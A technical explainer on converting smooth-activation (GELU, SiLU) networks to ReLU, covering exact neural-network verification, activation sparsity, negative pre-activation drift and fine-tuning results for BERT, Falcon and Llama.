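# Converting pretrained smooth-activation networks to ReLU by fine-tuning and distillation

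## Smooth activations, ReLU and exact verification

Converting a network to ReLU means turning a trained neural network whose neurons apply a curved function, such as GELU or SiLU, into one whose neurons apply ReLU, a function made of two straight pieces. An engineer can either replace the function inside the trained network and then train the network further, which *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) calls *relufication*, or train a new ReLU network to reproduce the old one's outputs, which is a form of distillation. Some people want to prove things about the network, and ReLU's straight pieces make exact proof possible. A separate group wants the network to run faster, and ReLU produces many zeros that hardware can skip.

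### Neurons, activations and feed-forward layers

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron in a layer produces one number in that layer's output. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies an activation function f to the result. With inputs x, weights w and constant b (the bias), the neuron's *pre-activation* is z = w·x + b and its output is f(z). Without activation functions, the whole stack would be equivalent to one linear map plus a constant, however many layers it had.

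Three activation functions matter most here:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z

| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

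ReLU, GELU and SiLU all multiply the pre-activation z by a gate between 0 and 1, which jumps at z = 0 in ReLU and rises gradually in the other two. Mirzadeh and colleagues write them as a single family, z · σ(βz). Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as β goes to infinity. Replacing GELU or SiLU with ReLU therefore changes a neuron's output most when z is near zero and very little when z is far from zero.

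Language models are mostly transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, and the activation functions sit in the feed-forward layers. A plain feed-forward layer has an "up" matrix U and a "down" matrix D, with biases b and c:

FFN(x) = D · f(Ux + b) + c

A *gated* feed-forward layer adds a third matrix, G, and multiplies two lists of numbers element by element (written ⊙):

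FFN(x) = D · (f(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The first transformer used ReLU, and so does Meta's OPT family. Falcon and MPT use GELU. Llama and PaLM use gated layers with SiLU as the activation (SwiGLU). Gating affects exact verification because a gated layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and their product is not piecewise linear even when the activation is ReLU.

Developers moved to smooth activation functions for slightly faster convergence and slightly better final accuracy, but the advantage seems small. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with the OPT architecture from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing only the activation function, and the models performed very similarly. That result would favour training with ReLU from the start, but most of the strong existing pretrained models use smooth activations, and retraining them takes far more compute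 than converting them.

### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The question is whether the output meets the condition for every input in the set. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, write this as

h(x) > 0 for all x in C

where C is the *input region* and h combines the network with the condition.

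Local robustness is the standard example. Suppose an image classifier gives each class i a score fᵢ(x), and a picture x₀ belongs to class c. Let C be the set of pictures in which every pixel is within some small ε of its value in x₀, and let h(x) be the smallest margin f_c(x) − fᵢ(x) over the wrong classes i. If h is positive throughout C, no change of at most ε per pixel can make the classifier choose another class. Testing cannot establish this because C contains far more pictures than anyone could try.

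Other conditions take the same form. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) lists the requirements that a loan decision not depend on gender and that two networks choose the same class on a given set of inputs. The second would be a natural check on a conversion, but one of the two networks is still smooth, so the query runs into the difficulty that conversion was supposed to remove. Without such a check, a proof about the ReLU network does not guarantee anything about the original.

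A verifier can also search for a counterexample, an input in C that breaks the condition. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls a verifier *sound* if its answers are always correct and *complete* if it always terminates. An *exact verifier* is both, so given enough time, it either proves the condition or returns a counterexample. Many faster methods solve a relaxed version of the problem. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a method can fail to verify an input that is robust, however long it runs.

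### One ReLU, two cases

Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers with three ReLU neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Suppose the input region is every point with x₁ between 2 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 3, and the condition is that f stays below 4.2. The condition holds because f is the maximum of x₁ and x₂, which is at most 4 in this region, but a verifier has to prove this from the network's weights alone.

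Verification begins with a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation z. In the first layer, if each coordinate of the input is within ε of the same coordinate of a centre x₀, then z is within ε‖w‖₁ of w·x₀ + b, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Here the centre is (3, 2) and ε is 1, so x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 3, x₂ is between 1 and 3, and −x₂ is between −3 and −1. The verifier then carries the bounds through later layers, where they usually get looser.

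What happens next depends on the signs, as Xiao and colleagues describe:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes its pre-activation through unchanged on the whole region, and the verifier replaces it with the identity.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron outputs zero on the whole region, and the verifier replaces it with zero.
- If l < 0 < u, the verifier may have to consider two cases.

A neuron is *stable* if its pre-activation keeps one sign over the whole region, and *unstable* if it can take either sign. Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable, which slows verification but does no other harm. In the example, the second and third neurons are stable, and f reduces to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Adding the separate upper bounds of the two terms gives 3 + 3 = 6, which is too weak to show whether f can exceed 4.2.

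So the verifier splits the first neuron into two cases. When x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the network outputs x₁, which is at most 4. When x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, it outputs x₂, which is at most 3. Both bounds are below 4.2, which completes the proof. The network is linear within each case, so finding its largest value is a linear program, which standard solvers solve exactly and quickly. If the condition had been f < 3.9, the linear program for the first case would have returned a counterexample such as (4, 2), where the output is 4.

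The same choice fits into a single system of constraints. Write a for the neuron's output and add a binary variable δ:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ),  δ ∈ {0, 1}

The constraints force a = z and z ≥ 0 when δ = 1, and a = 0 and z ≤ 0 when δ = 0. This *mixed-integer encoding* of ReLU is exact, meaning that the constraints allow every pair (z, a) the neuron can produce and no others. A whole ReLU network becomes a mixed-integer linear program with one binary variable for each unstable neuron.

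Solvers first let δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem back into an ordinary linear program. This relaxed program allows outputs that the network cannot produce. In the example, its maximum is 4.5, at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, with δ = ½ and a = 1.5, although the real neuron outputs 1 for those inputs. Since 4.5 exceeds 4.2, the relaxation does not settle the query, and the solver has to try δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately. Tighter values of l and u reduce this error, so verifiers do a lot of computation to tighten them before splitting into cases.

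*Branch-and-bound* is the general form of this search. In the version that Shi and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a pool of subproblems. For each subproblem it takes out, it picks a neuron, splits the range of its pre-activation in two, and computes a new lower bound on h for each part. It discards the parts where the bound is positive and returns the others to the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty. For a piecewise linear network, the search always ends if given enough time, because only linear programs remain once it has split every unstable neuron. The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues (2017) gives the same guarantee. It extends the simplex method for linear programs with rules for repairing violated ReLU constraints, and splits a neuron when repair does not work.

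Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The actual number is often much smaller, because some combinations of signs cannot occur and good bounds rule out many others at once. Still, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

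There is a theoretical reason to think that no clever method will remove this growth altogether. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Membership in NP is the easy half, since anyone who guesses the right sign for each neuron can check the guess with one linear program. For the hard half, Bollig translates 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three literals each, into a network. The clause "A or B or C" becomes

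1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

which equals 1 if at least one of the r's is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − r. Adding up the results for k clauses gives an output that reaches k exactly when some assignment satisfies all of them. The inputs must be 0 or 1 for this to work, and one extra neuron per variable can enforce that: between 0 and 1, the expression r − ReLU(2r − 1) is zero only at the two ends.

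NP-completeness does not prove that a long worst-case running time is unavoidable. P ≠ NP was still a conjecture on 24 November 2026, when Aaronson (2026) discussed new proofs of its algebraic analogue in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Even if the proof holds, it does not make verifiers faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

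All of this assumes that networks compute with exact real numbers, but actual hardware rounds them. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantized networks, which use low-precision integers, is PSPACE-hard when the condition being verified refers to individual bits. This class of problem is probably harder still.

### What goes wrong with a curve

Replacing ReLU with SiLU eliminates stable neurons. A ReLU whose pre-activation stays between 1 and 3, for example, is the identity on that interval and adds no work for the verifier. SiLU and GELU are not exactly linear on any interval of positive length, so every neuron whose input varies remains nonlinear, whatever the input's sign.

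Splitting the input interval reduces this error for SiLU but never eliminates it. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the straight line joining the ends of the SiLU curve rises up to 0.061 above it. Splitting the interval at 0 reduces the largest gap on each half to about 0.015, and halving again reduces it to about 0.004. Each halving divides the error by roughly four. ReLU has a larger initial gap on the same interval, 0.25, but one split at 0 removes it entirely.

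Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and Reluplex-style solvers all depend on a finite list of linear cases, so they can only handle a smooth activation by enclosing its curve between straight lines. A proof that uses this enclosure is still valid, because the enclosure contains everything the network can do. However, a violation may be spurious, because it may lie between the lines but off the curve. The solver is therefore no longer exact, since a violation can result from either a false property or a loose enclosure.

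Branch-and-bound can still prove many properties of smooth networks, and Shi and colleagues built the GenBaB framework to do this. The only sensible place to split a ReLU is at zero, but a smooth activation can be split anywhere in its input interval, and the midpoint is often a poor choice. GenBaB therefore computes good splitting points in advance, by minimising the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two sides of the split, and stores them in a lookup table for use in the search.

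If a property of a smooth-activation network holds with some margin, fine enough splitting should eventually prove it, and if it fails by a clear margin, a fine enough search should find a failing input. Queries that sit exactly on the boundary are harder. Isac and colleagues note that if a small error tolerance is allowed, deciding which outputs a network can reach is NP-complete for smooth activations, as it is for ReLU. Without a tolerance, they knew of no algorithm for smooth activations that was guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer.

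They also explained why one is hard to find. For networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU (the logarithm of 1 + ReLU), they proved that verification is decidable if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. That problem, open since the 1950s, is whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. In September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* still described a positive answer as a conjecture. The theorem does not cover SiLU or GELU. Because SiLU consists of arithmetic and an exponential, the algorithm in Tarski's problem would also make verification decidable for SiLU networks, but the theorem does not rule out an exact verifier for them if no such algorithm exists.

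Exact verification is a reason to convert a smooth network to ReLU. If the ReLU network does nearly the same job and its other parts are also piecewise linear, an exact verifier can in principle decide any query about it whose region and condition are linear. For practitioners, deciding boundary cases is probably a smaller attraction than the easier handling of neurons on every query, since a stable ReLU neuron needs no split and an unstable one needs only one.

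### The other motive: zeros

Most work on converting language models to ReLU aims to make inference more efficient, not to prove anything about the models. When a ReLU neuron in a feed-forward layer outputs exactly zero, the weights in D that multiply that output have no effect, so the computer can skip loading them and doing the multiplication. SiLU and GELU output small negative numbers where ReLU outputs zero, so the computer still has to load and multiply those weights.

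Mirzadeh and colleagues found that more than 90% of the activation outputs were zero in every layer of OPT models, which were originally trained with ReLU. Skipping the corresponding work cut the computation per token by 32%, from 6.6 billion floating-point operations to 4.5 billion. They used relufication to get the same benefit in Falcon and Llama, whose smooth activations produce almost no zeros.

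This work measures *activation sparsity*, the share of a layer's activation outputs that are exactly zero, averaged over typical inputs. High sparsity doesn't guarantee the stable neurons that help a verifier, because a neuron that is zero on nearly all ordinary text can still become active somewhere inside an input region.

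## Swapping the activation function without retraining

The simplest conversion replaces every GELU or SiLU in a trained network with ReLU and leaves the weights unchanged. This requires no training and gives a verifier the piecewise-linear activations it needs, but the new network computes a different function. The change in a single neuron's output is small and has an exact formula, while the effect on the whole network depends on the architecture and on where the pre-activations lie. In large gated language models, the swap destroys most of the network's ability until further training repairs it.

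### The error at one neuron

For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x and GELU(x) is xΦ(x), so they differ by x(1 − Φ(x)), which equals xΦ(−x). For x < 0, ReLU(x) is zero and the difference is −xΦ(x). One formula covers both cases:

ReLU(x) − GELU(x) = |x| · Φ(−|x|)

This gap is zero at x = 0, reaches its maximum of about 0.17 near |x| = 0.75, and then falls quickly, to 0.045 at |x| = 2 and 0.004 at |x| = 3. The same steps with the sigmoid in place of Φ give

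ReLU(x) − SiLU(x) = |x| · σ(−|x|) = |x| / (1 + e^|x|)

which has a maximum of about 0.28 near |x| = 1.28 and is still 0.14 at |x| = 3. SiLU is therefore the harder of the two to replace.

For the family x · σ(βx), the gap from ReLU is (1/β) · u · σ(−u), where u = β|x|. Its maximum is 0.28/β, which is 0.16 at β = 1.7, close to GELU's 0.17, and 0.035 at β = 8, a value that Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained with. No finite β makes the function piecewise linear, so even the network with β = 8 is still smooth.

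The swap can raise a neuron's output but never lower it, so the errors do not average out across neurons. For example, if the pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the mean output rises from 0.28 with GELU to 0.40 with ReLU, and the next matrix receives inputs with a higher mean than it was trained on.

### From one neuron to a network

In a plain feed-forward layer, the swap changes the output by D · g, where g is the vector of the neurons' gaps. With GELU, each gap is at most 0.17, so for any input, no output coordinate changes by more than 0.17 times the sum of the absolute weights in its row of D.

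A gated layer has no such guarantee. The change there is

D · (g ⊙ Ux)

so the up-projection multiplies each gap by a number that depends on the input. If a neuron's gate pre-activation is −1.28 and its up-projection value is 20, SiLU gives a product of about −5.6 and ReLU gives zero. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, use an error formula of the same form to analyse another method, which sets small gate outputs to zero. In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they found that this did more damage than setting small entries of the layer's input to zero, because the size of a gate output gives no information about the up-projection value it multiplies. Transformers usually normalise the input to a feed-forward layer, which limits Ux in any particular network, but the limit depends on the weights and no single number covers all networks.

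Errors also pass from layer to layer. Let e_l be the size of the difference between the two networks after layer l. The swap inside layer l adds a new error of at most ε_l, and the layer can stretch the error already in its input by some factor of at most K_l:

e_l ≤ ε_l + K_l · e_{l−1}

If ten layers each add an error of 0.1 and no layer stretches differences (K = 1), the final error is at most 1. If each layer can stretch differences by up to 50% (K = 1.5), the bound rises to about 11. The bound is probably very pessimistic for deep networks, because real errors partly cancel and rarely meet the worst case in every layer. But it explains why a small gap per neuron doesn't guarantee a small change in the output.

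### A property that holds for only one of the two networks

Consider two neurons with the same activation function a:

f(x) = a(x + 1) − a(x),  −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

With a = ReLU, the first neuron is stable because x + 1 lies between 0 and 2. Only the second neuron needs a split. For x ≤ 0 the function is x + 1, and for x ≥ 0 it is (x + 1) − x = 1. Checking these two linear pieces proves that the maximum is exactly 1.

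With a = GELU, f(1) = 2Φ(2) − Φ(1) ≈ 1.11. So "f is at most 1.05" holds for the converted network but not for the original, which violates it for every x above about 0.49, roughly a quarter of the input region. A property can also hold only for the original. The smallest value of the GELU version is 0.16, at x = −1, where the ReLU version gives 0, so "f is at least 0.1" is true of the original and false of the converted network. A verifier's counterexample to this property for the ReLU network would be a false alarm for the GELU network.

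A proof can still carry over if its margin is at least as large as the greatest possible difference between the two versions. The two versions of f differ by the gap at x + 1 minus the gap at x. Both gaps are between 0 and 0.17, so the versions never differ by more than 0.17, and a proof that the ReLU version is at most 1 also shows that the GELU version is at most 1.17. In a deep network, the accumulated bound would usually be too large to be useful. The argument also fails once fine-tuning changes the weights, because the two networks then differ in more than their activation functions.

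### Where the pre-activations lie

The gap between GELU and ReLU almost vanishes far from zero, so the damage from the swap depends on how a trained network's pre-activations are distributed. In many networks, most of them are negative. GELU's output for a negative input is never below −0.17, while its positive outputs can be many times larger. The swap therefore replaces small negative outputs with zero and hardly changes the large positive ones. This is the usual explanation for why conversion often does little lasting harm.

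The gap formula is symmetric, so a pre-activation of −0.75 causes exactly as much error as one of +0.75. Neurons convert with almost no error when their pre-activations are well below zero, not just negative, and they must be further below zero for SiLU than for GELU. Models also differ a lot in how many of their pre-activations are negative. After replacing the activations and fine-tuning, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 94% zeros in Falcon 7B and only 62% in Llama 7B. The distributions kept roughly the same shape during fine-tuning, so most of this difference existed before the swap.

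### The negative drift argument

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bug or Feature²* that training leaves many pre-activations below zero because the first steps of gradient descent push weights in a negative direction, whatever the data.

Their proof concerns a ReLU network with random initial weights. For a fixed input, each later ReLU either passes its pre-activation on or blocks it, so everything after a given layer acts as a single matrix V. The network's output is V · ReLU(p), where p lists the layer's pre-activations, and the column vᵢ of V is the effect of neuron i on the output. With a squared-error loss and a target y, the gradient for an active neuron is

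∂loss/∂pᵢ = Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) ReLU(pⱼ) − vᵢ · y

The initial weights have mean zero and do not depend on the target, so the last term averages to zero. The j = i term in the sum contains the squared length of vᵢ, which is positive. The other products vᵢ · vⱼ are zero or positive on average. Shvetsov and colleagues show this by considering two random weight vectors that both have a positive dot product with the same input. Each must point partly along that input, so on average they also point partly along each other. The average gradient is therefore positive, so gradient descent, which moves against the gradient, lowers the pre-activation.

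An untrained network's output is noise unrelated to the target, and lowering the activation of any active neuron reduces it.

Extending the argument from pre-activations to weights depends on the sign of the layer's input. A weight's gradient is the neuron's gradient times the input that the weight multiplies. After a ReLU layer that input is never negative, so gradient descent lowers the weight on average, and lower weights on non-negative inputs give lower pre-activations. The first layer is an exception because raw data usually has both positive and negative values. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, Shvetsov and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating the softmax as linear near zero, so the result is approximate.

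The theorems cover only ReLU networks at initialization, without normalisation layers that subtract the mean. They also do not bound the covariance term that averaging over many inputs adds. Conversion starts from a trained network with smooth activations, so the proof does not apply to it directly. Shvetsov and colleagues argue informally that most of the drift happens early, while the loss is large, and that later training does not undo it. For GELU and SiLU, they rely on experiments.

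They also describe the drift as self-amplifying, with lower pre-activations causing more drift. Their formula seems to imply the opposite, because the gradient is a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs and so should weaken as those outputs fall. This would also fit the plateau they observed after the first steps.

### Tests of the drift

In the cleanest experiment, Shvetsov and colleagues trained a five-layer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers, on random inputs paired with random targets, so the data had no pattern to learn. The average weight still became negative with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The drift was strongest with ReLU, weaker with the two smooth functions, and absent from the first layer, as the argument implies. The average weight also drifted when they trained the same network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In that experiment, the covariance term was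 three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the average weight. Momentum and higher learning rates sped up the drift.

The positive gradient also appeared in ResNet-18 (a convolutional image classifier), MaxViT-Tiny (an image model that combines convolutions with attention) and MP-SENet (a speech-enhancement model). In most of the networks where pre-activations were counted, between 60% and 80% were negative, and in GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, about 89% were negative.

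Some results suggest that weight drift only partly explains why so many pre-activations are negative. In MaxViT-Tiny with GELU or SiLU, the average weight drifted slightly upwards, yet about 70% of the pre-activations were negative. The effect of normalisation is also less clear than the theory implies. Shvetsov and colleagues say that subtracting the mean suppresses the drift. Their main example is ResNet-18, where batch normalisation comes directly before the activation and only 43% of pre-activations were negative. In the perceptron, however, layer normalisation also subtracts a mean, yet 67% of the GELU network's pre-activations were negative with it, against 64% without. It may not have helped there because it acts on the input to the weights, so the pre-activations can still shift.

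So the drift appears real, at least early in training and in most of the networks tested. The count of negative pre-activations is more useful for conversion, and it doesn't depend on the theory being right.

### Converting small networks

Shvetsov and colleagues also replaced GELU with ReLU in three trained networks, then fine-tuned them for one epoch (one pass through the training data).

| Network | Accuracy with GELU | Accuracy with ReLU | Negative pre-activations, before → after | Zeros after |
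|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 51.5% | 51.6% | 63% → 70% | 70% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 93.1% | 58% → 58% | 58% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 70.2% | 71% → 74% | 74% |

They also converted the ResNet to NoisyReLU, which adds random noise on the negative side during training and becomes ordinary ReLU afterwards. That version had 92.3% accuracy, and 55% of its activation outputs were zero. Across all four conversions, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points and between 55% and 74% of activation outputs became zero.

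The share of negative pre-activations changed little, so Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that conversion barely changes the weights. That is plausible, but they compared the signs of pre-activations, not the weights. The accuracies were measured after the epoch of fine-tuning, so they show that any damage to these networks took little training to repair, but not how far accuracy fell right after the swap.

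Conversion also did well against training with ReLU from the start. The converted perceptron beat one trained with ReLU throughout by 5 points (51.6% against 46.6%), and the converted MaxViT-Tiny was slightly ahead, although an extra epoch of training may account for some of this. The converted ResNet-18 did slightly worse, at 93.1% against 93.8%. All three are small image classifiers without the gated feed-forward layers used in Llama.

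It matters, too, how many zeros a network can tolerate. Shvetsov and colleagues controlled the share directly in 79 combinations of network and sparsity level, either by keeping only the largest GELU outputs or by shifting the pre-activations before ReLU. On average, performance stayed nearly flat up to about 70% zeros and then collapsed. They fitted the curve

performance = 0.978 − 0.635 · s^16.72

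where s is the share of zeros and 1 is the best result for that type of network. By this formula, performance falls by only 0.2% of the best result at s = 0.7, 1.5% at 0.8 and 11% at 0.9. So 70% is where the decline starts to become visible, and the steep part comes later.

The average also hides large differences between architectures. The plain perceptron's accuracy fell from 52% to 41% at 75% zeros and to chance at around 95%. ResNet-18 still had 90% accuracy with 90% zeros, MaxViT-Tiny lost less than 3 points at 93%, and GPT-nano's loss rose only from 3.279 to 3.286 at 91%. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, explain part of this tolerance. A perceptron with one still reached 27% accuracy at 95% zeros. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide for transformers, and Shvetsov and colleagues leave open whether it holds for models with billions of parameters.

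### The bare swap in large language models

Gated language models fare much worse without retraining. *CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaced SiLU with ReLU in Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B and tested them on eight tasks without any fine-tuning. Mistral's average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 32.3%, and Llama2's from 65.9% to 35.3%. On several tasks, accuracy was close to chance. The converted Mistral scored 50.4% on Winogrande, which has two options per question, and 25.8% on HellaSwag, which has four.

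The damage comes from which outputs ReLU sets to zero, not from the zeros themselves. When Lee and colleagues instead zeroed the 70% of SiLU outputs closest to zero, Mistral-7B still averaged 67.1%. ReLU removes every negative output, including those with large magnitudes, and keeps positive outputs with smaller magnitudes. Liu and colleagues call relufication without subsequent training "degenerate".

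One remedy is to change only the negative half of the function. In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) use an activation called R-S+, which is zero for negative inputs and equal to SiLU for positive ones. They argue that a full swap to ReLU is more disruptive because the network must adapt over the whole range of inputs. R-S+ differs from SiLU by up to 0.28, the same maximum as ReLU, but only for negative inputs.

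Earlier results from the same group suggest that replacing the activation on negative inputs causes most of the increase in loss. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models that chose between SiLU and ReLU with equal probability for each negative input. For positive inputs, one model used SiLU and another used ReLU. Switching to ReLU for all inputs, without further training, raised the validation loss from 2.143 to 2.530 in the first model and from 2.145 to 2.507 in the second. The increase was almost as large in the second model, even though its activation on positive inputs had not changed. Both models had been trained with ReLU on about half of their negative inputs, so an ordinary SiLU model would probably do worse.

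Verification with exact proofs requires the full swap to ReLU, because the positive half of R-S+ is still curved. Squared ReLU gave GPT-nano a lower loss than ReLU in experiments by Shvetsov and colleagues (3.251 against 3.290), but it has the same problem because its positive half is a parabola.

The swap does not seem to be safer in larger models. In the 2025 experiments, loss rose more in the 3-billion-parameter counterparts of the two models than in the smaller ones, from 1.995 to 2.753 and from 1.999 to 2.889. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the gap between the bare ReLU swap and their method at 50% zeros grew from 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama to 35 points in the 13-billion-parameter one.

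Several factors could explain why these models collapse while the small image classifiers lose almost no accuracy. SiLU has a larger gap from ReLU than GELU does, the up-projection multiplies that gap, and dozens of layers can compound it. The classifiers also had an epoch of fine-tuning before evaluation. This may matter most, because Falcon and Llama regained most of their lost accuracy once Mirzadeh and colleagues trained them further.

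## Fine-tuning a language model after the swap

After the swap, each layer of a language model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Further training on ordinary text, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, lets the weights adapt. In 7-billion-parameter models, this restored nearly all of the lost accuracy on standard benchmarks and took 3% to 5% as many tokens as Llama's original training. A gap of one or two points remained, and it is hard to tell how much comes from ReLU and how much from the extra training.

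### Early conversions of BERT

Researchers converted models this way before the word *relufication* existed. BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, uses GELU in plain feed-forward layers. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) wanted to split such layers into groups of neurons and run only the groups each input needs. This works best when most neurons output exactly zero, so they loaded BERT-Large's pretrained weights into a ReLU network and continued pretraining on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with every training setting unchanged.

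After 400 steps, the loss was close to that of the original model, whose pretraining had taken about 10,000 steps. The converted model's accuracy was 93.1% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and 84.8% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The original model's accuracy was 93.5% and 85.2%. More than 80% of inputs activated fewer than 10% of the converted model's neurons. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) describes converting the smaller BERT-base in the same way, with 5,000 steps of continued pretraining.

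BERT is a fairly easy case because its layers use GELU without gates. Users also normally train BERT on the task before they test it, which gives the weights a second chance to adapt, but models such as Llama have to answer questions without task-specific training.

### The two-stage recipe

Mirzadeh and colleagues converted Falcon 7B and Llama 7B in two stages. In the first, they replaced the activation function in every feed-forward layer with ReLU. This replaced GELU in Falcon and the gate's SiLU in Llama, where they left the multiplication by the up-projection unchanged.

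They then trained each model on 30 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They kept each model's original pretraining recipe, except for a fixed learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

In stage two, Mirzadeh and colleagues add a ReLU directly after each normalisation of the hidden vector, where the transformer had no activation function before. These normalisations come before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer, so the added ReLUs set roughly half of the inputs to the next matrices to zero. Stage one makes only the down-projection's input sparse, and that matrix accounts for about 30% of the model's computation. The matrices whose inputs stage two makes sparse account for about 55%. Stage two used 50 billion training tokens.

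Only stage one helps with exact verification. It keeps the number of nonlinear neurons the same and gives each one two linear pieces. Stage two adds a new ReLU for every coordinate of every normalised vector, and each of these may need a split. It also leaves the normalisation as nonlinear as before. Someone converting a model to prove things about it should therefore probably stop after stage one.

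### How much accuracy returned

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the models on nine tasks without giving them any worked examples. The third column below shows the share of down-projection inputs that are zero.

| Model | Average accuracy | Zeros | Billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original (GELU) | 66.8% | 1% | 6.6 |
| Falcon 7B, stage one | 65.2% | 94% | 4.1 |
| Falcon 7B, stage two | 64.8% | 95% | 2.2 |
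| Llama 7B, original (SiLU) | 68.4% | 0% | 6.6 |
| Llama 7B, stage one | 67.1% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Llama 7B, stage two | 66.4% | 65% | 2.9 |

After stage one, accuracy was 1.6 points lower for Falcon and 1.3 points lower for Llama. Lee and colleagues measured a drop of about 30 points in Llama2-7B after the swap without fine-tuning. The two groups used different versions of Llama and different tasks, but the comparison suggests that fine-tuning recovers roughly 95% of the lost accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues tracked accuracy during training and found that most of the recovery came early.

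Scores on some tasks fell by more than the average. Falcon's biggest drop in stage one was on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. Its score fell from 74.5% to 69.2%, while its scores on TriviaQA and WinoGrande hardly changed. LAMBADA is the task closest to ordinary next-word prediction. In most of the others, the model chooses among a few given answers, so it can get somewhat worse at predicting text without changing its choice. After stage two, both models had also lost about 5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

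Conversion lowered the original Llama's HellaSwag score by 1.7 points, from 56.9% to 55.2%. The 2023 preprint misprints the original score as 69.9%, which would make the drop almost 15 points. The version published in 2024 gives 56.9%, which fits the printed average.

OPT models already use ReLU, so Mirzadeh and colleagues applied only stage two to them. OPT 6.7B fell from 59.8% to 58.6%, and OPT 2.7B from 54.5% to 53.1%. The extra ReLUs after normalisation therefore lowered scores even in models that had used ReLU from the start, by about as much as replacing GELU or SiLU did in stage one.

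The savings in Llama look large for a model with only 62% zeros because each zero in the gate lets the computer skip both the neuron's up-projection value and its weights in D. Lomeli and colleagues calculate that if each of the layer's three matrices takes M operations and a share s of the gate outputs is zero, the layer needs (3 − 2s)M operations instead of 3M. At s = 0.62, this is a saving of 41% on the feed-forward layer.

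### Stable pre-activations and the shifted ReLU

Fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of pre-activations in Falcon and Llama, so before any training, an engineer can predict the share of activations that ReLU will set to zero by running the original model on some text and counting the negative pre-activations.

The gradients suggest one reason for this stability. Write g = Gx and u = Ux for the two projections in a gated layer, y for the layer's output, and q = Dᵀ · ∂loss/∂y for the gradient that reaches the neurons. Then

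∂loss/∂gᵢ = f′(gᵢ) · uᵢ · qᵢ  and  ∂loss/∂uᵢ = f(gᵢ) · qᵢ

With SiLU, the activation's value and derivative at the pre-activation gᵢ are both nonzero for almost every token. With ReLU, both are zero whenever gᵢ is negative, so a token for which the neuron is off changes none of that neuron's weights and can't directly raise gᵢ. The pre-activation can still change, because other tokens activate the neuron and earlier layers change its input, but these effects are weaker than a direct gradient.

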